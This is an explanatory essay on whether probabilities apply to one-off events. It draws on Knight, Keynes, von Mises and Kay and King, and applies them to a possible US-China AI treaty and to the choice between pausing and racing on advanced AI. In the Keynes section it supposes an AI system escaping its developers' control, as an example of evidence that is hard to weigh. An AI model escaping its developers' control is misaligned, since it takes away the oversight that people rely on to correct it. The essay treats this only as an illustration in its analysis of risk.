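# Whether probabilities and reference classes apply to one-off strategic choices about advanced AI

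## What it means to give a probability to something that happens once

People routinely put probabilities on events that can happen only once, such as the result of a particular election, the end of a war, or the first development of an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Philosophers and economists have argued for about a century over whether such numbers mean anything and whether anyone should act on them. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes published the classic doubts in 1921. The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the classic reply in 1926, arguing that a probability is a person's degree of belief. The argument now has practical importance because governments and companies are deciding how fast to build advanced AI, and people on every side quote odds for things that have never happened.

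A modest example is whether the United States and China will join a treaty on AI by 2030. In March 2024 Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, opened the question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, meaning any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The pooled forecast for 2030 was 20% that October and 19% in July 2025. A near-identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* be signed by the two countries, stood at 35% in early 2025. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, which usually takes ratification, so some gap makes sense. But 15 points is a lot, and only 19 people had answered the second question. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments began talks in September 2026, but a dialogue doesn't count as a treaty,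 so the outcome is still open.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to an AI treaty being in place by 2030. In 2030 there will either be a treaty or not, and nobody will ever observe the 20%, which raises the question of what it measures.

Mathematics alone doesn't determine what the probability of a one-off event means. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov reduced probability to a few axioms: no probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive outcomes occurs is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms don't determine the initial probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out. If the probability of a treaty is 0.2, the probability of no treaty must be 0.8, but 0.6 and 0.4 would also satisfy the axioms. The choice between them depends on what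 a probability is, and philosophers have traditionally recognized five main answers to that question.

### Five readings of "20%"

On the most familiar reading, the probability of an outcome is its frequency, the share of cases within some class in which it occurs. In 1876 the logician John Venn wrote of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". On this reading, 20% has to mean something like that one in five of the arms treaties that rival powers seriously discussed came into force within six years. Someone else could count all treaties on new technologies and get another number. This is the reference class problem, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other readings have versions of it. Narrowing the class doesn't help. If it contains only this treaty, the frequency will be 0 or 1, just as a fair coin tossed once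 has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1.

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace counted possibilities instead of past cases. He divided the number of favorable cases by the number of all equally possible ones, so a fair die lands even with probability 3/6. This works well for dice because manufacturers make them symmetrical. For a treaty, it is unclear which cases to count. Counting "treaty" and "no treaty" gives a treaty a probability of 1/2, but counting "treaty", "failed talks" and "no talks" gives 1/3, and nothing in the situation favors either division. The same problem arises outside politics. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally possible, the chance that a cube has a side under half a foot is 1/2. But those same cubes have faces under a quarter of a square foot and volumes under an eighth of a cubic foot, so the chance is 1/4 if all face areas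 are equally possible and 1/8 if all volumes are.

A third group, with Keynes among its early members, took probability to be the degree of support that a body of evidence gives to a claim. A detective can ask how strongly the evidence points to one suspect without imagining a long series of identical murders, so this view can apply to one-off events. The 20% would be the support that everything now known about Washington, Beijing and past arms control gives to a treaty by 2030. The number is hard to work out, though. Carnap calculated exact values for toy cases. With three objects, the probability that the third has some property starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 once one of the others turns out to have it. But infinitely many other rules also adjust probabilities to evidence, and Carnap could defend his own only as simple and natural. Ramsey objected that he could not perceive these relations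 of support at all, and that other people disagreed about them.

Physicists most readily interpret a probability as a physical tendency. Karl Popper wanted to make sense of statements such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2", which appear to describe the atom rather than anyone's opinion of it. By analogy, the political situation in the two capitals would have a tendency of strength 0.2 to produce a treaty. Popper first tied these tendencies to repeatable experiments and later extended them to whole, particular situations. Donald Gillies objects that claims about a tendency on a single occasion are untestable. A physicist can count decays in a large quantity of radium, but nobody can rerun the years up to 2030 to see how often a treaty results.

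That leaves degree of belief, or credence, which is a person's confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, defined it by the price a person considers fair for a bet. Someone whose credence in the treaty is 20% regards 20 cents as the fair price, buying or selling, for a ticket that pays a dollar if the treaty exists by 2030. Betting arguments are meant to show that credences should follow the axioms of probability, because an opponent can make a certain profit from anyone whose prices break them. This interpretation applies to any event, including one that happens only once. It also allows a person to believe something absurd with 99% confidence without breaking any axiom.

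The Metaculus figure is most naturally understood as this last kind of number, a pooled summary of many people's credences. It primarily describes what the forecasters believe, and it is evidence about the treaty only to the extent that they are good judges of treaties.

### Von Mises and the single death

Probability is hardest to apply to one-off events when it is understood as frequency, and the strictest defender of that view, the Austrian-born mathematician Richard von Mises, accepted this. He identified probability with the value that a frequency approaches in an endless sequence of observations, which he called a collective. His standard example, explained in his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, was death. One observes a large group of healthy 40-year-old men, writing 1 for each who survives his 41st birthday and 0 for each who dies before it. As the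 list grows, the share of zeros settles down, and its limit in the idealized endless list is the probability of death. That probability applies to the group, and for one named man, however much a doctor knows about his health, the phrase "probability of death" has, in von Mises's words, "no meaning at all for us". He saw no contradiction in one event belonging to several collectives and having a different probability in each.

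Von Mises did not object to people calling isolated facts "probable". He compared the word to "energy", which has a loose everyday sense and an exact sense in physics. He only declined to apply the mathematics of probability to questions such as whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that von Mises's rule excludes too much. Collectives are infinite and real populations are finite, so "probability of death" should be meaningless for a million people as well as for one. Von Mises had already answered in 1940 that geometry uses infinite lines even though every line anyone draws is finite. That seems fair for a million men, since the death rate in a group that large varies little. It doesn't help with a single treaty, where there is no sequence to idealize, but von Mises never claimed that it did. *Resolving the Reference Class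 Problem at Scale* similarly concludes that, in modern machine learning, statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for one individual.

His conclusion that a single event has no probability depends on defining probability as limiting frequency. Someone who offers 20% as a credence can accept that reasoning without giving up the 20%.

### What makes an event singular

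A singular event is one with no repetitions close enough to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 2020 US presidential election, the last game of the 2019 basketball play-offs, the Civil War and Kennedy's assassination as examples of unrepeatable events. Some of these are more isolated than others. Presidential elections come every four years, with polls, and a forecaster learns something from each. *Risk and uncertainty*, an essay against drawing any sharp line here, similarly argues that earlier viruses and military interventions are at least slightly informative about new ones. That seems right, although slightly informative evidence can leave a range of estimates too wide to use.

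An event can be more or less of a one-off, and this depends on more than how few similar cases there are. The process that produces the event may also change from one case to the next. Limiting frequencies require a stable set-up, and a coin that someone reshapes after every toss doesn't have one. AI development looks a lot like the reshaped coin. A long run of harmless releases covers only systems less capable than the next one, and the difference in capability is what people worry about.

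The stakes also affect whether there can be repeated trials. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes risk as the case where one can be confident about what would happen over many trials but not over a few. Insurers rely on this, because premiums from thousands of policies cover the loss on any one of them. If a single trial could end in human extinction, there may be no later trials to average over. The treaty has few close precedents and the politics behind it keep shifting, but if talks collapse in 2029 they can resume in 2031. The first AI that outperforms people at nearly everything would also have few close precedents and arrive in shifting conditions, and if the pessimists are right about what could go wrong, there might be no second attempt.

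### Expected value and conditional probability

Averaging over trials is also the simplest way to understand expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a bet that wins $100 with probability 0.2 and loses $10 otherwise:

0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × (−$10) = $12

A gamble can have an expected value of $12 even if no single play can pay $12. Over a thousand plays the average payoff comes close to $12, which is a good reason to care about expected value, but that reason doesn't apply to a gamble played only once. Frank Ramsey, and later Leonard Savage, gave a reason that does. They showed that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as though maximizing expected utility, however often the choice comes up. Whether a rational person has to meet those conditions is a further question.

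A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. To find it, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of the thing given. For the chance that a fair die shows 1, given that it landed odd:

(1/6) ÷ (3/6) = 1/3

An official deciding whether to push for a treaty needs two conditional probabilities, the chance of a treaty if both governments push hard and the chance if they don't, and can't work them out from an overall probability of 20%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one-in-three chance that both governments push hard, that a hard push has a 50% chance of success, and that without one the chance is 5%. The overall probability is then 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 5% = 20%. It would also be 20% if a hard push made no difference and the chance were 20% either way.

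### Pausing and racing

The same holds for the larger choice about advanced AI. Pausing means deliberately delaying or halting the development of more capable AI, whether by one company, one state, or several under an agreement. Racing means developing more capable AI as fast as possible to be ahead of rivals. Many choices fall between the two. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made slowdown commitments, a mild form of pausing discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims for a much stronger form, agreed between states, where superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Lawyers now also discuss "pacing", a partial slowdown by agreement. Salib argues in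 *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

Probabilities enter this choice even when nobody states one. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side has sufficient confidence that the other is constrained too. She thinks enforceable brakes could supply that confidence without trust. "Sufficient confidence" here amounts to a high enough probability that one rival is constrained on one occasion.

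### Three different objections

Someone who objects to a number like 20%, or to a stated chance of AI catastrophe, may mean any of three things:

- (a) No such probability exists.
- (b) A probability exists, or someone can state one, but it is not reliable.
- (c) Someone can state a probability, but it should not justify public policy.

Writers often treat unknown probabilities and meaningless ones as the same. In a standard textbook distinction from 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa separate risk, where probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are "completely unknown" or "not even meaningful". But it only makes sense to look for an unknown probability if it is meaningful.

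Different kinds of evidence bear on each claim. Claim (a) is about what the word "probability" means, so data can't settle it. Von Mises accepts it for single events, but if a probability is a degree of belief, the claim is false for anyone willing to give betting odds. Claim (b) is at least partly empirical, because others can check the record of a forecaster who has made many predictions. Claim (c) is about what governments owe the people they govern. A minister might trust a forecaster's 20% and still refuse to ban a technology on the basis of a number that citizens can't examine.

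(c) also doesn't follow from (b). The philosopher Dominic Roser, whom *Risk and uncertainty* quotes, compares throwing away poorly grounded probabilities to a pilot with bad eyesight closing her eyes. The comparison is weaker if the pilot has other information to rely on. With a working altimeter or a co-pilot who can see, she might do better to ignore blurred vision that she tends to trust too much.

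Claim (a) does lead to (c), since a probability that doesn't exist can't justify anything. But a person who dismisses a stated chance of AI catastrophe as meaningless for this reason also can't defend racing on the ground that the chance is small.

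## Knight and Keynes: uncertainty that cannot be measured

People who say that one-off events have no probability usually cite Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), but his position was more qualified, and he was trying to explain why profit exists rather than how to forecast. Competition ought to remove profit, because if rivals could foresee what a product would sell for, they would bid up the price of labor and materials until no profit was left. But business owners agree on the prices of labor and materials before they sell the product, so they make a profit or a loss when the future differs from what people expected.

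Chance alone doesn't produce profit, though. In an example Knight took from the economist von Mangoldt, a champagne maker can't say which bottles will burst in the cellar but knows from experience roughly what share will. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the share is 5% and each bottle bursts independently of the rest. Out of 10,000 bottles about 500 will burst, and in 19 seasons out of 20 the loss will be between about 456 and 544. The maker can include that loss in the price of champagne, like the cost of the corks. A maker with only a few bottles can get the same security by sharing losses with others, as insurance does. Profit must therefore come from uncertainty that nobody can turn into a cost in this way, and Knight looked for it by asking how people arrive at probabilities.

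### The die, the burning building and the factory

Knight called a probability *a priori* if it could be calculated without trials. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that the chance of a six is one in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. This kind of probability requires cases that are alike except for truly indeterminate influences, and businesses almost never face such cases.

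Statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can calculate from first principles how many buildings in a city will burn down next year, so fire insurers tabulate past fires, sort buildings into classes and adjust for whatever is unusual about a particular one. The resulting probability describes the class, and Knight doubted that anyone would confidently assert that one building "really" has some definite chance of burning on one day. He also noticed that sorting can go too far. If a group of men were exactly alike and in exactly the same circumstances, they would all die at once or all survive, leaving no probability to measure. The members of a useful class must therefore be similar but not identical, and Knight had no formula for how similar they should be.

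People fall back on estimates when they can neither calculate a probability nor find it by counting cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to spend heavily on expanding his works. The manufacturer takes account of whatever he can measure, but in the end he makes a judgment. He can't calculate the probability that this judgment is wrong the way he could for a roll of a die. To measure it, he would have to find a group of similar decisions and count how many went wrong, but his own decision is so particular that there aren't enough others like it. Knight wrote that he has "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

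In the next chapter Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. They can't measure the second kind because the situation is "in a high degree unique", so there is no group of instances in which to find out how often each outcome occurs.

Like von Mises's argument, this one depends on a premise about what a probability is, here that a true probability must come from calculating or counting. Someone who thinks a probability is a degree of belief will reject that premise. Knight partly anticipated this objection and answered it over several pages that popular accounts of him tend to skip.

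### What Knight conceded

"Nothing in the universe of experience is absolutely unique", Knight wrote, so people can always form a class if they accept a loose enough idea of similarity. A manufacturer deciding whether to extend his factory could look up what share of all factory extensions succeeded. Knight found it hard to imagine anyone basing the decision on that figure, but he allowed that the method might have some validity in other situations. He concluded that estimates differ from statistical probabilities only in degree. A very uniform group of insured lives lies near one end of the scale and a nearly unprecedented judgment lies near the other, and he thought no real case lies exactly at either end.

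On Knight's account, then, how closely the nearest available cases resemble advanced AI matters more than whether it falls under risk or Knightian uncertainty.

Knight also insisted that people do judge probabilities in nearly unique cases, a fact that he said "can hardly be overemphasized". The manufacturer estimates both how the expansion will turn out and how far to trust that estimate, and what he does depends as much on the trust as on the forecast. Knight disagreed with the economist Irving Fisher, who had held that there is only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. In the treaty example, an official who says 20% and would defend it against any challenge differs from one who says 20% with little confidence, and Fisher's account does not capture that difference.

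But Knight warned against treating a judgment as if it had some objective chance of being right, a way of talking that he called "meaningless and fatally misleading". The manufacturer's trust in his own judgment looks like a probability because he can write it as a fraction. Knight kept the word "probability" for estimates only because he saw no hope of changing how people talk.

Knight concedes that when there is no group of similar situations, the person making the estimate may still have made decisions in all sorts of situations, and that person's successes and failures can serve as the reference class. He thought businesses rely on this constantly when they choose managers and set their pay, although nobody reduces it to a definite statistic.

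Knight drew some evidence from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, whose underwriters would insure a business against the postponement of a royal coronation or guarantee the weather in a place with no weather records. They had almost no data for any one of these policies, yet Knight reported that the premiums covered the losses as long as the underwriters were competent and cautious. The policies had nothing in common except that somebody had used judgment to price them, and apparently that was enough for the good and bad guesses to offset each other.

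He set limits on this method. The regularity shows up only after the fact, and a working life is too short to build much of a record. Outsiders also struggle to check the judgments, because much of their basis is in the judge's head. The method works much better for someone who makes hundreds of judgments than for someone who makes three, and a record of pricing coronations may not help with pricing something unlike anything in that record.

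### A single case with everything at stake

Right after defining his terms, Knight says that for someone deciding about a single case, it makes "no difference for conduct" whether anyone can measure the uncertainty. Suppose a man can take one of two gambles, once. The first has a 20% chance of failure, measured from thousands of cases. The second has a 20% chance of failure in his own best judgment. The thousands of cases would help him if he were going to take the first gamble many times, because he could treat the failures as a cost. For a single try they don't help in that way, and both estimates give him the same guidance.

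Knight then qualifies this by saying that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a case as completely isolated, because gains and losses from different decisions offset each other over a lifetime. The only exception he allows is a decision that puts someone's whole fortune, or life, at stake. He adds that a person's attitude to a case should depend on its importance and on how often cases of that size are likely to come up, as well as on the probability of success.

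Knight was thinking of individuals, but a decision that could destroy a civilization is the same exception on a larger scale. His claim that there is "no difference for conduct" between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty seems to apply most exactly here, because there are no other cases to average over. Someone who judges that a course of action has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe can't dismiss the figure just because nobody measured it. If a measured 10% would be reason enough to stop, so is a judged 10%, provided it is their best judgment.

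Knowing the probability also isn't enough to decide whether to take a gamble. A gamble that triples the stake 99% of the time and loses it 1% of the time has an expected value of 0.99 × 3, or nearly three times the stake, so anyone could sensibly take it repeatedly with small sums. But a person who stakes everything they have each time can't offset a loss with later gains, because they have nothing left to bet. Their probability of getting through a hundred rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

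Knight's ways of coping with uncertainty also mostly fail at this scale. He lists pooling many cases, handing the uncertainty to specialists willing to bear it, and spreading the loss. Spreading helps because it is better for a hundred people to lose a thousand dollars each than for one person to lose a hundred thousand. But a civilization has nobody outside it with whom to pool or share. That leaves Knight's other methods, which are better prediction, more control over the future and a preference for less uncertain activities.

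Supporters of a pause could claim all three of these. Supporters of racing would answer that a hostile rival who develops advanced AI first also puts everything at stake, and that being ahead is a form of control. Knight doesn't settle this disagreement, but his reservation does count against the common description of AI as one more risky venture whose successes will make up for its failures.

### The dispute over what he meant

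Milton Friedman, who had been Knight's student at Chicago, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty. He wrote in his 1962 textbook that he hadn't used it "because I do not believe it is valid" (quoted in full in Bhide's *Frank Knight*). He followed the statistician Leonard Savage in holding that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Kenneth Arrow, another Nobel-winning economist, had earlier expressed a milder doubt, remarking that Knight's uncertainties behave surprisingly like ordinary probabilities. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* describes Knight's distinction as clashing with the whole subjectivist conception of probability, which makes risk and uncertainty indistinguishable.

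Knight said that business people put numbers on unique events all the time. Friedman's objection would work if Knight had denied this. But Knight denied that those numbers describe a measured group of cases, and Friedman's "as if" doesn't address that. For a single decision the two nearly agree, since Knight also thought that the source of the number makes no difference to what a person should do.

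LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, went further and called the usual interpretation a misreading. They argue that Knight shared the modern assumption that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by "uncertainty" he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. Markets can collapse through moral hazard, where people take less care once they are insured, or through adverse selection, where the worst risks are the keenest to buy insurance. Parts of Knight's text support this reading. He says that uniqueness alone doesn't explain why businesses can't insure their decisions, and he blames an "obstinate" moral hazard. If an insurer covered a manufacturer against his own bad judgment, the manufacturer would have less reason to judge well, and the insurer couldn't see whether he had tried.

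But the same paragraph of Knight counts against them. He says the typical business risk cannot be insured because it cannot be measured, and cannot be measured because it cannot be classified. On his account, then, insurance fails because there are no similar cases to group the risk with.

Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, also start from classification but interpret it differently. They think Knight's deepest worry was that people can't list the possible outcomes in advance. In the standard economic model of used cars, sellers know better than buyers which cars are lemons, but everyone agrees that some cars are lemons and what a lemon is. Langlois and Cosgel argue that Knight's manufacturer has to use judgment and intuition to work out what might happen before he can attach probabilities to it.

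This seems half right. Knight does say that profit would vanish if people knew all the possibilities and the probability of each, and he mentions events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error. But when he says there is no basis for classifying instances, he is mostly talking about finding other cases like this one, not about listing outcomes. The difference matters because a forecaster can always divide the future into "treaty" and "no treaty", or "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", without knowing every way in which either could come about. Unforeseen possibilities make it harder for her to arrive at a probability, but she can still state one.

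In *Radical Uncertainty*, a 2020 policy note, the economist John Kay accuses LeRoy and Singell of rewriting history to claim that Knight had not meant what he clearly said. Kay is right that Knight thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty fundamental. His argument is weaker if he takes Knight to have denied that people hold probabilities for unique events, because Knight explicitly says that they do.

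Knight is partly to blame for the confusion. LeRoy and Singell, whom Bhide quotes, sympathized with readers who decide that he "simply had no very clear idea of what he was talking about". Knight never wrote a follow-up, and some scholars claim that he later played down the distinction or gave it up.

### Keynes and probabilities without numbers

Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* came out in the same year, but he wrote for philosophers, and economists at first ignored the book apart from a few early reviews, according to *F. H. Knight's Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit and J. M. Keynes' Treatise*, an introduction to a centenary collection on both books. Keynes (1921) understood probability as the support that evidence gives to a claim, and he compared it to distance. A town is three miles away only from some starting point, and a claim is probable only given certain evidence. He thought that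 this support usually has no size that a number can express.

Keynes expected readers to object that Lloyd's would quote a price on practically anything. In August 1912 it charged 60% for insurance against Woodrow Wilson winning the US presidency, 30% against William Taft and 20% against Theodore Roosevelt. Those rates add up to 110%, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%. A broker who sold £100 of cover against each man would collect £110 and pay out £100. He could set prices that left him ahead whoever won without a reasoned estimate of anyone's chances.

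Keynes's other example was the *Waratah*, a ship that had disappeared off South Africa. The rate for reinsuring her rose as time passed, fell when search ships set out, and rose again when somebody found unidentified wreckage. It fell again when people remembered a vessel that had drifted helpless for two months and survived. Keynes asked whether anyone could pretend that quotations of 75%, 83% and 78% on successive days were rationally determined.

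Knight, who used the same insurance market as an example, was impressed that the premiums for strange one-off policies covered the losses, while Keynes noticed that the individual figures were partly arbitrary. Both observations can be true, because a batch of prices can be sound on average even if each price could easily have been ten points higher or lower. Someone assessing a forecaster's 20% probability for a treaty needs to know whether the forecaster's general record or this particular number is in question.

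Keynes found a more sympathetic example in the law courts. A newspaper ran a beauty contest with 6,000 entrants. Readers would vote for 50 finalists, from whom Seymour Hicks would choose 12 winners. One finalist, who had come top in her district, didn't get a fair opportunity to attend the final selection, and she sued for the value of her lost chance. The defense said that this value was incalculable because it depended on Hicks's personal taste. The appeal judge disagreed, since 12 prizes for 50 women made the average chance about one in four, and he let the jury's award of £100 stand.

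Keynes thought this was rough justice, and explained that the court had to ignore some of what it knew to get a number. Winning her district must have made her chances better than average, but nobody could say by how much, and the judge's taste mattered too. The defense wanted to count her as one of 6,000 entrants, which would have made her chance 0.2% instead of 24%. Keynes called that preposterous, since everyone knew she had reached the last 50. The case shows that a precise figure can come from leaving out the evidence that makes a case unusual.

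Keynes rejected the common reply that every probability has a number, even if people don't always know it. A traveler may say that he doesn't know his chance of dying in a railway accident until he sees the statistics. In Keynes's view, the statistics are new evidence that gives the traveler a new probability, rather than revealing a number that was there all along. Keynes thought a probability could be unknown only when someone reasons badly from the evidence they already have.

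Keynes thought some probabilities can't even be ranked against each other. His example is whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high, which suggests fine weather, but the clouds are black. He was prepared to argue that sometimes rain is not more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not.

Keynes used similarity to explain how it could be impossible to rank two probabilities. A book bound in red morocco, a goatskin leather, resembles a blue morocco book more than a blue calfskin one, because the leather matches. It also resembles a red calfskin book more than the blue calfskin one, because the color matches. But there may be no answer to whether the blue morocco or the red calfskin book is closer to the original. Keynes thought probabilities can similarly lie on different paths between impossibility and certainty. People can compare two probabilities on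 the same path, as when a thunderstorm makes it less likely that a walker gets home alive, even if they can't say how much less likely.

Ramsey soon attacked the logical relations on which Keynes's theory rests, but Keynes's examples can stand without them. If we ask whether the next AI system will escape its developers' control, the long run of harmless releases is something like the high barometer, and the rise in capability is something like the black clouds. It isn't obvious that the two together support a probability of 3% or 30%, or even a judgment of "less likely than not".

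Keynes's advice about the umbrella was to decide on a whim and not waste time debating it. That is sensible when the worst outcome is a wet coat, but it doesn't help when the stakes are high. His theory also gave no procedure for acting on probabilities that have no number. Zappia, in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, argues that these can be handled as intervals, and decision theorists since Keynes have developed rules for choosing with ranges of probability.

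### Weight of evidence

Two people can give the same probability even when one knows far more than the other. Keynes described this as a difference in the weight of evidence. The probability depends on the balance of favorable and unfavorable evidence, while the weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight.

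Keynes compares two urns. In the first, everyone knows that half of the balls are white and half are black. In the second, nobody knows the proportions, and any ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 from either urn, but more evidence supports the 1/2 for the first urn.

A slightly altered version illustrates the difference. Suppose the second urn holds either three white balls and one black, or one white and three black, with the two mixtures equally likely. A player names a color, draws one ball and wins $100 if the color is right. The chance of winning is 1/2 with either urn, so the bet is worth $50, and a player who must bet at once has no reason to prefer either urn.

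Now suppose that the player may first draw a sample ball, look at it and put it back. With the first urn this is pointless. With the second, a white sample raises the probability that the urn is mostly white from 1/2 to 3/4, and the chance that the next ball is white becomes:

3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8

A black sample likewise makes black more likely. Betting on the color of the sample raises the value of the bet from $50 to $62.50, so seeing a sample from the second urn is worth $12.50, while seeing one from the first is worth nothing.

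Low weight matters most when it's possible to find out more before deciding. Keynes wrote that when people know little and could easily learn more, the best course is often to learn more. At some point further inquiry isn't worth the trouble, but he found no evident principle for locating that point. People who want to pause AI development to study the systems would accept a delay to gain weight, and they face the same difficulty when asked how long the pause should last.

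Keynes warned against confusing weight with the probability that a probability is right, or with the narrowness of a range. If the evidence supports a claim to degree 1/2, and adding new evidence raises that to 3/4, the original evidence alone still supports the claim to degree 1/2. As for ranges, someone may believe that a quantity lies between 5 and 9, with the middle values most likely, and then learn that it must be 5, 8 or 9. They know more than before, yet their uncertainty about the value may have grown. Similarly, experts whose estimates of AI risk drift further apart over a decade may still have learned something.

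The first warning separates Keynes from Knight, who described the manufacturer's trust in his own estimate as a kind of probability that the estimate is correct. Knight said that action depends on this trust as much as on the estimate, while Keynes was unsure whether weight had "much practical significance". The urn example suggests that each was right about a different situation, because weight can make a large difference to someone who can wait before betting but makes none to someone who must bet immediately.

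### "We simply do not know"

Keynes returned to the subject sixteen years later as an economist. In *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), a reply to critics of his book of the previous year, he accused earlier economists of treating the future as if they could calculate its risks the way an insurer does. He thought their theory might work for goods that people make and consume quickly, but that it worked badly for investment, which pays off at a distant and often indefinite date.

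Keynes ranks his examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette isn't uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He then lists the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. He writes that "we simply do not know" about these matters, and that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

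People often quote Keynes's "We simply do not know" without the sentence that follows. In it, he says that the need to act compels practical people to overlook this "awkward fact" and to behave exactly as they would if they had multiplied each prospective advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. He describes this behavior with some irony and does not recommend it. He then asks how people manage it while saving their faces as "rational, economic men".

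Keynes answers that people rely on conventions. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, and that current prices correctly reflect future prospects. Knowing that their own judgment is worthless, they also copy everyone else, who may be better informed. Because so little supports these conventions, they can collapse without warning when the mood changes.

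A pooled forecast, such as Metaculus's 20% for a treaty, could combine what many people separately know, or it could reflect a few guesses that everyone else has stayed close to. Readers can't tell which from the number alone. One sign of the second would be a figure that jumps when opinion shifts and nothing else has happened.

Readers disagree about how far the 1937 passage goes. Kay says that Keynes had briefly accepted Ramsey's argument for personal probabilities and then returned to his earlier position. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, considers it controversial whether Keynes meant that uncertainty can't be measured at all. If "calculable" means "numerical", which seems the more natural reading, the passage is consistent with the *Treatise*, where probabilities without numbers can sometimes still be compared.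 In February 1937 a well-informed person could reasonably have said that a European war had become more likely than it was ten years earlier, and Keynes gives no sign of denying this. It would have been much harder to defend putting the probability at 40% rather than 60%.

### Which claims Knight and Keynes support

*Keynes and Knight on Uncertainty* (Packard, Bylund and Clark, 2021) notes that economists have long thought Knight's and Keynes's ideas of uncertainty largely overlap. They overlap less than this view suggests on the three claims that critics of such numbers may be making.

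Knight supports claim (a), that no such probability exists, only for objective probability. He thinks that where people can neither calculate nor count, a judgment has no objective chance of being right. On the probabilities people actually state, he is closer to claim (b), that the number exists but may not be reliable. Its reliability depends on who states it, and that person's record of past judgments is some evidence of it. He doesn't argue for claim (c), that the number shouldn't justify public policy. He wrote about private business, and his phrase "no difference for conduct" counts against (c) if anything. Supporters of (c) could still use his point that insurers can't examine what is inside a manufacturer's head, because citizens are in much the same position when a government restricts a technology based on an expert's estimate.

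Keynes rejected (a) in 1921. He held that evidence about a one-off event supports a conclusion to some degree, though often that degree has no number. He admitted that the choice between "no probability" and "a probability without a number" was partly a matter of definition. The *Treatise* therefore supports a critic who calls a 15% chance of AI catastrophe more exact than the evidence allows, but not one who says the evidence tells us nothing about how likely catastrophe is. The 1937 article is closer to (a), but it rules out only probabilities that someone could calculate.

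Keynes supports (b) less than he might seem to, because on his theory a probability with little weight is still the right one given the little evidence available. As for (c), he never says that governments should refuse to act on such judgments. He expected them to act anyway, and to tell themselves afterwards that they had done the calculation.

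## Kay and King: radical uncertainty and the case against invented numbers

Keynes observed in 1937 that practical people act as though they had calculated probabilities that nobody can calculate. John Kay, who defends Knight's distinction, and Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013, think this pretense has since become normal professional practice. In their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they argue that banks, governments and intelligence agencies invent probabilities for events that have none, and make worse decisions as a result. *Beyond Positivism*, a favorable academic review from King's College London, places the book in a tradition that runs from Knight and Keynes to Friedrich Hayek and Nassim Taleb.

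Their argument has four steps:

1. A probability needs a stable process behind it. Either people know the mechanism, as in a card game, or they have long records from conditions that stay the same, as with car accidents.
2. A probability also needs a complete list of the possible outcomes.
3. Most important events in business, politics and finance lack both.
4. So a number attached to such an event measures nothing, and it hides how little anyone knows.

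### Their terms

King calls uncertainty resolvable when people can remove it by looking something up, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or can describe it with a known probability distribution, as with a spin of a roulette wheel. All other uncertainty is radical. King's example is COVID-19. People knew that a pandemic was possible, but not when or where it would start, or what type of virus would cause it.

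Kay and King took the terms "small world" and "large world" from Leonard Savage's work on the axioms of expected utility. In a small world, someone can list everything that might happen. Savage wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way. His son Sam Savage, replying to Kay and King in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), says his father meant the axioms to pick out the best choice only in small worlds. If so, Kay and King disagree with the economists who later applied the theory to everything, not with Savage.

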